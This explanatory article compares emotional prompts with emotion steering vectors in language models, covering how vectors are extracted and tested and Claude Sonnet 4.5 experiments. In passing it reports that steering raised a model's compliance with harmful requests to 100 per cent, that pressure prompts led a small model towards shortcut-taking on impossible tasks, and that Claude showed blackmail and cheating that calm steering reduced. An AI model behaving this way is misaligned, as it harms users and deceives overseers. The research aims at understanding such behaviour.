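# Do emotional prompts and emotion steering vectors act on the same internal representations in language models?

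## Two ways to make a language model act emotionally

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Someone who wants it to write angrily can change its prompt, the text it starts from, for example by adding an order to sound furious or a furious complaint. Researchers with access to the model's internal workings can instead take a list of numbers that represents anger, called an emotion vector, and add it to the numbers the model computes as it runs. Both methods can produce an angry reply.

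Emotional prompts and steering vectors may not work by the same means. If they do, an experiment that pushes a model towards desperation with a vector also indicates how a desperate situation in the prompt will affect it. Otherwise, the experiment may indicate very little about prompts. The question is about the model's representations (what its internal numbers encode) and its behaviour, not whether it feels anything.

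### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A vector is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model that has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers for each token. In each layer, a component called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "it" can reflect which noun the word refers to. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations.

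Both components read a token's vector, compute something from it and add the result back without overwriting the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any layer, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. The stream also has so many dimensions that layers can store different information along different directions, which makes it sensible to look for one direction that represents anger.

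After the last layer, the model converts the vector of the final token into a score for every token it might write next. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final position has access to the whole prompt. In a chat, this position is often the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply begins. Researchers often measure at this "Assistant colon" to predict what sort of reply is coming.

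### Making an emotion vector and adding it

Dong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Emotion Generation with Emotion Vectors*, use about the simplest method. They assembled 500 questions likely to provoke an emotional answer, 100 each for joy, anger, disgust, fear and sadness, and had a model answer each question twice, once neutrally and once with a prompt asking for the emotion. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and subtracted the neutral average from the emotional one. They then averaged these differences over all the questions for one emotion, which mostly cancels out the topics of individual questions and gives a vector for that emotion at that layer.

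Adding the vector, which researchers call steering, takes one line of arithmetic. If *h* is the residual stream at some layer and *v* is the emotion vector, the model carries on with

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

where the number *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* pushes away from the emotion. The prompt stays as it was, and so do the model's trained parameters. Where to add the vector is a matter of trial and error. Dong and colleagues add one at every layer, while in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) the small model Qwen-3-4B responded best to vectors at layers 25 and 26 alone.

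A question about how it felt to taste spoiled food at a party normally gets the reply that a language model has no taste buds. With the disgust vector, the reply in Dong and colleagues' example begins, "I swear, my stomach just dropped!" Stronger steering can also pull replies off topic. Dong and colleagues tested a general vector, the average of all five emotions, on eleven models. On Llama 3.1, it raised the probability that a classifier gave to "emotional" from 0.33 to 0.85, and to 1.00 at double strength, but a score for staying on topic fell from 0.93 to 0.61 and then to 0.32. Llama 3.1 was an unusually bad case (nine of the eleven models scored 0.9 or more for topic at single strength), but all eleven models' topic scores fell when the strength doubled.

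In one of their examples, the steered model is asked when a store closes and writes a short scene in which a clerk gives the closing time and a customer says how worried they had been about not making it. The reply is emotional, but the emotion belongs to an invented customer, so even with a vector it isn't obvious whose emotion the model produces.

The source of a vector also affects what a match with a prompt can show. A vector built from instructed answers is, by construction, the average effect of an instruction on the activations, so we would expect an instruction to be angry to move the model along it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built their vectors for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from short stories about characters who feel the emotion. This method does not guarantee a match with a prompt, so whether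 there is one has to be tested.

### Four kinds of emotional prompt

A prompt, by contrast, changes the activations only indirectly, through the tokens the model processes. To measure an emotional prompt's effect, researchers run the model on it and on a matched neutral prompt, then subtract the neutral activations from the emotional ones at the same layer and token. This prompt-induced shift is the natural quantity to compare with an emotion vector, but it also includes the effects of any other differences between the two prompts, such as their politeness or a hint about which answer would please the user.

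"Emotional prompt" can mean at least four things. An instruction can set the tone of the reply, as in "Answer as someone furious." A user can also report their own emotion. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, for instance, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences like "I am extremely angry" in front of medical exam questions. A stakes prompt names no emotion and only mentions what depends on the answer, as in "This is very important to my career." A situation prompt also names no emotion but describes circumstances that would alarm or delight a person, such as a deadline seven minutes away with the work unfinished.

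These kinds of prompts probably differ inside the model because they attribute the emotion to different parties. An instruction attributes it to whoever writes the reply. "I am furious" attributes it to the user, and a good reply to a furious user is usually not furious. A prompt that mentions stakes may not convey an emotion at all. Mentioning a career, for example, could mark the user as anxious or just signal that the answer needs care. When a prompt describes a situation, the model has to infer both the emotion and who feels it. An eviction notice affects the user, while a deadline on the model's own task affects the assistant, the character the model is playing.

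*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) makes a similar distinction for human writing. It separates four things: the emotion an author experiences, the emotion the author expresses, the emotion a reader perceives in the author, and the emotion the reader feels in response. A model is in the reader's position when it receives "I am furious" and in the author's position when it is told to write furiously.

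Prompts with different wording can still have similar internal effects. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, coding tasks that have no honest solution and varied the tone of a follow-up message. One version said that senior leadership was watching the demo, and another said that the system was down and every minute cost real users. Relative to a calm follow-up, both messages shifted the final layer's activations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.957 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). Some of this similarity may come from the method, because both shifts were calculated by subtracting the same calm average. Usman also measured the activations at the end of the model's answers, so the shifts reflect what the model had written as well as what it was told.

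The size of the shift was also a poor guide to behaviour. The outage message moved the activations furthest (41.0 on Usman's measure) and led to openly shortcut-taking language in 3 of 20 runs. A message that said a narrow shortcut was acceptable moved them least (24.1) and led to such language in 11 of 20. Permission to cheat is more an instruction than an emotional appeal, so this result shows how easily an "emotional" prompt can carry other content.

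### Emotional phrases and emotion directions in 2023

Research on emotional prompts and research on emotion vectors began within a few months of each other, largely separately. In July 2023 Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, added eleven phrases, including the career sentence, to the prompts of 45 tasks and reported gains on six models. The gains depended heavily on choosing the best phrase for each task. On one set of 24 tasks, without worked examples in the prompt, the average score rose from 51.65 to 55.24 with the best phrase, but only to 51.98 when averaged over all eleven. That October Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, gave LLaMA-2-Chat-13B more than 1,200 short scenarios, addressed to "you" and free of emotion words, and found that its activations separated into clusters for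 six emotions as they passed through the layers. They derived a direction for each emotion and added it to the model's activations. The model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 100 per cent with the happiness direction, but stayed at 0 with the sadness direction.

Later studies found weaker effects from emotional prompts than earlier work had claimed. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, found that threats and offers of a tip made no meaningful difference on hard academic benchmarks, and Zhao and colleagues found that fixed emotional openings usually change accuracy only slightly. In their work on emotion directions, Zou and colleagues concluded that the model represents emotions "both of others and itself", but their emotion experiments do not distinguish the two. A scenario that begins with "you" could be about the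 model or about a character in a text. A vector that makes a model cheerful may also make it agreeable.

### Three possible answers

The prompt and the vector may produce the same internal state. On this view "answer as someone furious" and the anger vector are two handles on one mechanism, the prompt-induced shift should point along the vector, and each should change the same behaviours. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a mathematical picture that suits it. There a model behaves as if it held odds on a concept, such as "this text is happy". The prompt supplies evidence that moves the odds, and steering moves the odds the model starts from, by a fixed amount whatever the prompt contains:

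log odds = starting log odds + evidence from the prompt + steering shift

A happiness vector should therefore make the model act more happily even when the input is gloomy. In the experiments, steering and context combined to shape behaviour, and with long contexts the behaviour was already near its maximum at every steering strength. However, two influences can add up in the output without interacting earlier in the network, so the formula alone does not show that they act on a shared internal state.

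Emotional prompts and steering vectors might also share an emotion concept but attach it to different parties. A model might store "the user is angry" and "this reply is angry" along separate directions. Sofroniew and colleagues report that in Claude, the directions for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's are nearly perpendicular. If that holds generally, a furious message might barely change activation along the anger vector, even though the model had represented the anger as information about the user.

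The two methods may instead work through different mechanisms and still produce similar words. An instruction to sound furious might rely on whatever lets a model write a limerick or a contract on demand, while a vector added at a late layer might do little more than make angry words likelier. The difference would show only in tests of behaviour that depends on more than vocabulary. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In its comparison, prompts worked most consistently and vectors gave the finest control of intensity. Success on one type of test (the model's reports about itself, its open-ended writing, its choices) did not carry over evenly to the others.

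The answer may differ among the four kinds of prompt. For example, an instruction could produce the same internal state as the steering vector, while a user's anger activates only the "other party" direction.

Much of the dispute is about whether the model reads an emotion as content or adopts it. The model reads an emotion as content if it represents it as a fact about the text or about someone else. It should then be able to report that the user is furious, and its reply should suit a furious person, perhaps with an apology and a calm explanation. The model adopts an emotion if the emotion shapes its own reply as it would a person's, which for anger means bluntness, hostility or harsher judgements. Both predict that the reply will change, so a change alone can't distinguish them, but the kind of change can help. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), every emotional prompt,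 including anger, made the output less toxic. That is hard to reconcile with adopted anger, though the study ran no significance tests.

Polite replies to angry users are weaker evidence than they seem that a model has not taken on the users' anger. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), models rarely answered angry or disgusted users in kind, yet a one-line system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) could greatly shift the emotions they expressed. Models trained to sound professional could be hiding an adopted emotion, or they could have none to hide. A probe, which is a simple readout of some property from the activations, may detect anger very accurately, but *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this shows the information is present and leaves open whether pushing the activations along the same direction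 would change the text. A more revealing test is behaviour unrelated to the user's mood. For instance, a model that had taken on a user's anger ought to grade a stranger's essay more harshly in the same conversation.

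## How to test whether a prompt and a vector do the same thing

When a prompt shifts a model's internal representations, only part of that shift may be related to emotion. To compare the prompt with an emotion vector, researchers need to measure how much of the shift lies along the vector and test whether that part changes the model's behavior.

### Splitting the shift in two

Let *h* be the residual stream at some layer and token. The prompt-induced shift is

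*d* = *h*(emotional prompt) − *h*(neutral prompt)

Now rescale the emotion vector to length 1 and call it *v*. The dot product *d*·*v*, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, gives the distance that the shift covers along *v*. The shift then splits into two parts:

*d* = (*d*·*v*)*v* + *r*

The remainder *r* contains everything in the shift that is perpendicular to the emotion vector. Because the two parts meet at a right angle, Pythagoras' theorem applies:

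|*d*|² = (*d*·*v*)² + |*r*|²

The cosine similarity between the shift and the vector is (*d*·*v*)/|*d*|. Its square, (*d*·*v*)²/|*d*|², is the share of the shift's squared length that lies along the emotion vector.

Suppose a shift is 10 units long and has a cosine of 0.2 with the anger vector. It runs 2 units along the vector and about 9.8 units in other directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in size. A cosine of 0.2 is almost thirteen times as large, so chance alone would very rarely produce it. Yet the part of the shift along the anger vector accounts for only 4 per cent of its squared length (0.2² = 0.04). Accounting for half would take a cosine of 0.71. A researcher can therefore correctly report that a prompt activates the anger vector far more than chance would, even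 though 96 per cent of the shift's squared length lies in other directions.

Comparing with only one vector may also miss overlap that comparing with several would find. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) took the direction that separates positive from negative tweets in a small Qwen model. Its cosine with a single direction from four unpleasant emotions to four pleasant ones was 0.076, or 0.6 per cent of the squared length. They also measured coverage, the share of a direction's squared length that lies in the space spanned by several emotion vectors. Their eight emotion vectors covered 59 per cent of the tweet direction, while a random space of the same dimension would cover 0.8 per cent. The low cosine came largely from one component that accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation among neutral texts. When they removed it from the emotion vectors,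 the cosine rose to 0.717, but the coverage rose only to 67 per cent.

### Projections and cosines

The simplest test uses the projection *d*·*v* alone. If it is reliably positive for angry prompts, those prompts move the activations towards the ones the model has on angry text. The projection takes little compute, and researchers can repeat it at every token to follow an emotion through a conversation.

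The projection's units mean little by themselves, though. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered several small models towards happiness at similar relative strengths. The projection rose by 16 in Llama-3.2 3B and by 7,591 in Gemma-3 1B. Jeong attributes much of this gap to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar directions whatever the text. The average cosine between unrelated factual sentences was 0.69 in the instruction-tuned Llama model and 0.99 in the instruction-tuned Gemma model. The chance level of 0.016 is therefore not a useful baseline for raw activations. It works better for shifts, because the subtraction removes what all texts have in common, but a dominant component like the one in Khan and colleagues' model can still make unrelated shifts point in similar directions. A safer baseline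 is the cosine between the emotion vector and the shifts produced by unemotional prompt changes, such as a change of topic.

A large projection might also reflect only vocabulary. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced the language model with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context, and averaged them over each story. Although the prompt used to generate the stories banned naming the emotion, the averages predicted the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51 per cent of the stories, against 8 per cent for a uniform guess. Stories about grief share many words even when they don't use the word "grief". An angry prompt could likewise raise the projection because it contains words that are common in angry texts. Changing only a number in the prompt to make the situation more or less serious largely avoids this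 problem because the wording hardly varies.

The cosine improves on the projection by accounting for the remainder, but it still measures geometry, not the effect on behaviour. Two directions with a low cosine can have the same effect, since different vectors can produce the same outputs, as *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows. A high cosine does not prove that the effects match either. Usman made a steering vector from the shift that followed the prompt permitting a shortcut, so the cosine between that shift and the vector was 1 by definition. In the 0.8B model, the prompt had made shortcut-taking more common, but adding the vector lowered the probability of choosing a shortcut from 15.8 to 11.8 per cent. In a 2B model, the vector worked in the expected direction. Usman used only four forced-choice questions, too few to establish a real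 reversal, but the result illustrates why a geometric match needs a behavioural check.

### Comparing the arrangement of emotions

Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between emotions rather than the directions of their vectors. A researcher could measure how prompts for 21 emotions shift the model's activations, and separately build a steering vector for each emotion. Each set yields 210 pairwise distances. The two lists of distances correlate if pairs that are close in one set, such as "gloomy" and "sad", are also close in the other, and pairs that are far apart in one, such as "gloomy" and "blissful", are also far apart in the other.

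The method can compare models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions, where a cosine isn't defined. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 among five model families. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 had a correlation of 0.81 despite opposite results on Jeong's behavioural tests of compliance, so models can arrange emotions similarly and still behave differently.

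The main weakness of similarity analysis for comparing prompts and vectors is that distances stay the same when the whole arrangement rotates. If a model stored the user's emotions in one set of dimensions and the assistant's in another, with the same layout in each, the correlation would be 1 even though every cosine between the two sets would be 0. In that case, a prompt and a vector could share an emotion concept but attach it to different parties. Similarity analysis cannot rule this out, but a high correlation together with low cosines would be good evidence for it.

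Topics can inflate the correlation too, since prompts for "angry" and "hostile" may both involve quarrels. Researchers can correct for this by measuring how much the topics overlap and controlling for it statistically. When *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (2026) did this in comparing models with human experts, the correlation dropped by 0.29, but a substantial match remained.

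Jeong also compared two ways of extracting emotion vectors within one model. In one, the model read emotional passages, and in the other it wrote emotional stories. The two arrangements of vectors correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. A correlation of 0.09 is very weak evidence that models represent an emotion differently when they read it and when they express it, because changes within the writing method also lowered the agreement sharply. Storing the model's numbers less precisely, with the method otherwise unchanged, reduced agreement with the original result to 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama. Changing eight settings of the method, including the number of stories, the layer and the token position, reduced it to 0.02 or 0.03 in both models.

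### Removing the emotional component

Projection, cosine and similarity analysis all observe the model without interfering, so they cannot show whether it uses a prompt's anger in its reply. To find out, a researcher can run the model on the emotional prompt and reset only the emotional component to its neutral value:

*h′* = *h*(emotional prompt) − (*d*·*v*)*v*

This is a form of activation patching. The remainder *r* stays unchanged, so any change in behaviour comes from the part of the shift that lies along the emotion vector.

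Take some invented rates. A model cheats on 20 per cent of tasks after a neutral prompt and on 60 per cent after a desperate one. With the desperation component removed, it cheats on 50 per cent. The prompt added 40 percentage points and the removal took away 10, so a quarter of the effect runs through the component:

(60 − 50) / (60 − 20) = 0.25

The other three quarters of the behavioural effect come from something else, perhaps a different emotion or a hint in the prompt that cheating is acceptable. The squared cosine doesn't determine how much of the effect a component produces. A component that makes up 4 per cent of the shift's squared length could produce a quarter of the effect, all of it, or none.

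The reverse experiment adds only the component to the neutral run, giving *h*(neutral prompt) + (*d*·*v*)*v*. This is ordinary steering at the strength the prompt produces. Researchers often choose a steering strength that produces a clear effect, so they may push the model much further than any prompt does. If the cheating rate rose from 20 to 30 per cent here, the component's estimated contribution would be a quarter in both experiments. The two estimates could also differ. For example, later layers might restore what the researcher removed, or the component might only matter in combination with the rest of the shift.

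The position of the patch also matters. A patch at the Assistant colon leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, and the model can still attend to them as it writes. Patching the entire shift first is therefore useful, because if that does not reproduce the prompt's effect, removing one component at the same position is uninformative.

Small samples also make the test harder. With 100 runs per condition, the difference between 60 and 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 10-point drop could easily be due to chance. Using 400 runs per condition would halve the standard error.

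A removal test also needs a control that changes the activations by the same amount, because any disturbance can harm a model. Khan and colleagues removed their whole emotion space while the smaller Qwen model classified tweets, and its accuracy fell from 87.2 to 77.8 per cent. Removing a random space of the same dimension lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. However, the emotion removal had changed the activations about six times as much, measured by squared length. When Khan and colleagues scaled it down to match, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than the random removal, and by 1.1 points more in a larger model. On film reviews the extra losses were smaller, and none remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A random direction is a weak control even when matched for size, since it probably doesn't correspond to anything the model represents. Removing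 the direction of a different emotion, or of politeness, would be a harder test.

### Matches that the method builds in

If researchers derive a vector from instructions to sound angry, and it matches the effect of another such instruction, the match shows only that these instructions have consistent effects, not that the vector represents anger in general.

Testing a vector on held-out examples only partly shows whether it generalises. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a direction for pain from 25 models. They measured how well it separated pain from other content by the probability that a random painful sentence projects further along it than a random control sentence. This probability was 0.93 to 1.00 on the sentences used to extract the direction and 0.91 to 1.00 on held-out sentences, so the direction clearly generalised beyond the sentences used to extract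 it. But the held-out sentences came from the same dataset and shared its format and its writers' habits. For a test of prompts, the vector should come from a different kind of text, such as stories about third parties when the prompts are messages from a user.

Subtracting the same neutral average from the averages for two emotional prompts creates a subtler built-in agreement between the resulting shifts. If the three averages differed only by independent random noise of equal size, the two shifts would still have an expected cosine of 0.5, because both contain the noise from the neutral average. Using separate neutral runs for each shift removes this effect. It may have inflated the agreement between Usman's near-identical shifts for the outage and leadership messages, especially as the calm baseline itself asked for a truthful answer. However, the shifts for the outage message and a message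 that invited curiosity had a cosine of −0.25, so the shared baseline did not make every pair agree.

The choice of comparison texts can also change how distinct two emotions look. Tagliabue and colleagues' pain direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with fear when they subtracted controls that included frightening sentences, because this also subtracted fear from the pain direction. Barenholtz points out that the cosine was 0.58 when they measured both directions against neutral sentences.

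Topic and style are harder to remove, because angry messages tend to be about grievances and to contain exclamation marks. Tagliabue and colleagues addressed this with controls that each share one property with pain, such as threats without harm or painless bodily sensations. One version of their dataset kept a rigid template and changed only a word or two. They also wrote sentences about painless injuries, which projected well below the painful sentences but above the other controls, so the direction still reflected some injury as well as pain. An equivalent design for anger would include the same complaint in a calm voice and an excited message with as many exclamation marks.

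### How much agreement to expect

Noise in the measurement of either a prompt's shift or a vector pulls the cosine between them towards zero. The highest cosine still possible with that noise is called the noise ceiling. Without knowing the ceiling, a low cosine is hard to interpret, because a value of 0.5 could be a poor match or could be close to the highest possible.

The usual way to estimate it is to split the prompts into two halves, compute the shift from each half and compare the two. If the halves agree at *r*, the reliability of the full set is 2*r*/(1 + *r*). *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the relation for correlations, and the same algebra works for cosines when the noise is independent:

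observed agreement = true agreement × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If the vectors from two halves of a prompt set have a cosine of 0.5, the reliability of the full set is 0.67. If the emotion vector comes from so many stories that its noise is negligible, even a perfect match would produce a measured cosine of only √0.67, or about 0.82. An observed cosine of 0.4 would then correspond to a true cosine of about 0.49. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) examines this one-sided ceiling, which accounts for noise in only one of the two things compared, for comparisons with brain recordings.

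Two steering vectors for the same behaviour can differ because they were built from different prompt formats, even when there is little noise in either. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B, mostly to do with personality and opinion, not emotion. For each behaviour they used the same questions in seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or an answer already filled in. The cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Random error explains almost none of this spread, because vectors built from 200 to 500 examples in a single format had cosines above 0.99 with one another.

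Nevertheless, all seven formats produced vectors that promoted the intended behaviour on average, and no format clearly beat the others. If we required a high cosine before saying that two interventions do the same thing, many pairs of these vectors would fail. Similar average effects are not enough to show a shared mechanism either. In a fuller account of the experiment, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that behaviours that were easy to steer with one format tended to be easy with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. On individual questions, the agreement was much more mixed and sometimes negative. A prompt and an emotion vector that both raise cheating by 20 points might therefore do so on different tasks, which only a task-by-task comparison would reveal.

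Some of the low cosines may come from comparing activations at different token positions. The researchers read the activations at the answer when it was filled in, and otherwise at the token just before where it would go. Braun suggests that choosing an answer and continuing after one require different computations. Emotion studies have the same mismatch when they average a vector over the words of a story and then compare it with a shift at the colon after "Assistant". A low cosine there could be due to the difference in position rather than the emotion.

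High cosines can also mislead if the wrong emotions score almost as well. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, built emotion directions for Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, from recordings of ten speakers. To test how well each direction held up across voices, Kuli built it twice, from separate halves of the speakers. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, while anger from one half and surprise from the other had a cosine of 0.60. Different emotions looked even more alike when their directions shared speakers, and Kuli attributes about a third of that apparent similarity to the voices.

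We would therefore learn very little in this model from finding that a prompt's shift had a cosine of 0.6 with the anger vector, since a shift towards surprise would have about the same cosine. A probe at the same layer distinguished the two emotions 88 per cent of the time, so the information that separates them was present, but the averaged directions mostly missed it. When Kuli steered Moshi towards anger, a classifier gave the speech a probability of 0.18 for anger and 0.33 for happiness. Removing half of what the emotion directions had in common helped with anger but not with surprise. Sadness was more distinct, as its two directions agreed with each other by 0.58 more than with any other emotion's. When Kuli steered towards sadness, the classifier rated the speech as sadder than real recordings of sad speakers.

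## Claude Sonnet 4.5: whose emotion do the vectors register?

If a user writes about something frightening and a fear vector activates, it might reflect the user's fear, the danger itself, or the tone of the reply the model is about to write. Sofroniew and colleagues ran experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that help separate these possibilities.

### Making 171 vectors from stories

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to build a fence or a student accused of plagiarism. Claude wrote 12 short stories for each combination of topic and emotion, or 205,200 in all. The researchers told it not to use the emotion word or direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances. In one story for "desperate", a footballer who missed selection for the national team sends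 the head coach a 1,200-word email listing her statistics.

The researchers then ran Claude on the stories and averaged the residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token because the emotion should be apparent by then. To get a vector, they averaged over the 1,200 stories for one emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions:

*v*(desperate) = mean over desperate stories − mean across all emotions

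Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so the topics largely cancel out, as does anything common to all emotional stories. Dong and colleagues subtracted neutral answers instead, so their vectors keep that common part. A prompt that made Claude's activations more emotional in general, without favouring any one emotion, might therefore hardly show up on Claude's 171 vectors.

Some of what remained in the emotion vectors had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce it, the researchers ran Claude on emotionless conversations between a person and an AI and found the main directions that together accounted for half the variance in its activations. They then removed each emotion vector's component along those directions. This made the readings steadier from one token to the next, but the main findings also held without this step.

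Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the same method to Google's Gemma 2 27B and found a similar arrangement of emotions. However, much of that arrangement was already present in the fixed vectors that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer.

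### Prompts that leave the emotion unnamed

To see whether ordinary messages activate the vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In one, the user has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. In another, the user hears someone breaking in while their phone is dying. At the colon after "Assistant", the vector for the intended emotion generally stood out. The "loving" vector was also active for all twelve messages, including the one about the break-in, where the user expresses no love. This fits a model preparing a caring reply better than one registering the user's mood.

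Vocabulary could still explain some of this, since words such as "eviction" and "unemployed" are common in desperate texts. Barenholtz found that static word vectors also recognise emotion in human-written comments covering 27 emotions. Excluding every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered their score by only about one point, from 79–82 to 78–81, where guessing gives 50.

Sofroniew and colleagues also ran tests in which only a number changed. In one, a user has taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and the number is the dose in milligrams. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active at the colon after "Assistant" and the "calm" vector became less active. A large number is not frightening on its own, so the model has to combine the number with the drug to produce this pattern.

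A second Tylenol prompt separates the danger from the user's feelings. The user feels great, has just taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and wants help getting more. In the late layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, on the user's words and, most clearly, at the colon. Even during the user's turn, an emotion vector can respond to the meaning of the situation rather than the user's feelings.

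### From early layers to late ones

The emotion a researcher finds also depends on the layer. In another pair of prompts, a user who has been married for ten years writes that things have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately. Both versions continue with the same sentence about an anniversary party with close friends and live music. At the word "hard" or "good", the two versions differed most in the early layers. Over the shared sentence about the party, the early-layer activations were almost the same, but the late-layer activations still differed substantially. At the colon, the "happy" vector was much more active in the "really good" version.

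Early layers therefore mainly represent the emotional associations of the current word, and later layers add context. Negation shows the same progression. At the emotion word itself, early layers responded about equally whether or not the user was feeling the emotion. By the late layers, activation for the negated version had dropped to near zero. A researcher who compared a prompt that mentions anger with an anger vector at an early layer could find a good match even if the prompt said the user was not angry.

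The late layers can also recover the emotion of someone other than the user or the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 texts in which two people felt different emotions, followed by a sentence that mentioned both people again. When a word in that sentence, such as "her", referred to a calm friend, the "calm" vector rose in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

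### The user's full stop and the Assistant colon

For most of the twelve messages that don't name an emotion, a suitable reply has much the same emotional tone as the message, so the activations could reflect the tone of either. The researchers wrote eight more prompts where the two tones should differ. In one, a user cheerfully plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. In another, a user has had chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing. Every prompt ends by asking what Claude thinks. The researchers compared the vectors' activations at the full stop before that question with those at the colon after "Assistant".

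The two sets of activations had a correlation of only 0.11. The "loving" vector rose substantially at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user had expressed. The researchers then measured the vectors over the first 20 tokens of each of Claude's replies. Activations in the reply correlated at 0.87 with those at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the user's full stop. Squaring these correlations shows that activations at the colon account for about 76 per cent of the variation in the reply's activations, and those at the full stop for about 35 per cent.

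This is the most direct evidence that activations at the colon reflect the coming reply, but it comes from only eight prompts. Sofroniew and colleagues chose them because the user's emotion and the reply's should differ, so the 0.11 is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. Some of the 0.87 may also come from Claude's habitual tone. If "loving" is high at the colon and in the reply regardless of the message, that alone will make the values at the two positions more similar.

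The three correlations are also hard to reconcile. If they described the same measurements, activations at the full stop and the colon would together predict those in the reply almost perfectly, which is implausible for text sampled from a model. The correlations may come from different selections of vectors, in which case comparing the 0.11 directly with the 0.59 would be a mistake.

Another experiment supports the same reading of the colon without relying on these prompts. It compared Claude before and after post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. One message praised Claude as wise and "basically perfect". After post-training, the "happy" and "jubilant" vectors were less active at the colon, and the "uneasy" and "troubled" vectors were more active. The replies changed in the same direction, since the earlier version sounded flattered and the later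 one described the praise as a bit uncomfortable. Both versions received the same message, so the change at the colon must come from the model. Across the prompts in this comparison, the changes in vector activity were larger in later layers, as we would expect if those layers prepare the reply.

### Vectors for the present speaker and the other speaker

A position near the end of a prompt can represent the emotions of both parties, and stories about one character cannot be used to separate them. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, each with a randomly assigned emotion, such as an excited person and a melancholy assistant. From these they built four sets of vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and who was speaking.

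The four sets of vectors formed two pairs. In the present-speaker pair, for example, the vector for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turn pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector for the human's anger during the human's turn. The two sets for the party who was not speaking also matched each other. Vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular between the pairs.

Both kinds of vector arrange the emotions similarly. Together with the low cosines, this is good evidence that Claude uses the same emotion concepts for both parties but stores them along different directions. Replacing the labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced very similar vectors, so the directions aren't specific to users and assistants. The researchers could not rule out a separate representation of the Assistant's emotions that their method missed. *Functional Emotion Without Character*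 (2026) describes the representations as "relationally indexed" and takes them as evidence about emotion concepts, not complete emotions.

The original story vectors resemble the present-speaker vectors more than the other-speaker ones. The stories are about fictional characters, but the prompt asked for a mix of first-person and third-person narration, and in a first-person story the speaker is the one with the emotion. Even in the third person, a character's emotion shapes the next words much as a speaker's does.

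The present-speaker vectors only partly resemble the story vectors. On messages that conveyed an emotion without naming it, they accounted for an average of 66 per cent of the variation in the story vectors' activations, but much less for "calm" and "loving". Both emotions are important to the study's conclusions, since "loving" is part of the evidence for a caring reply and steering with "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that people may express these emotions differently in dialogue and in stories.

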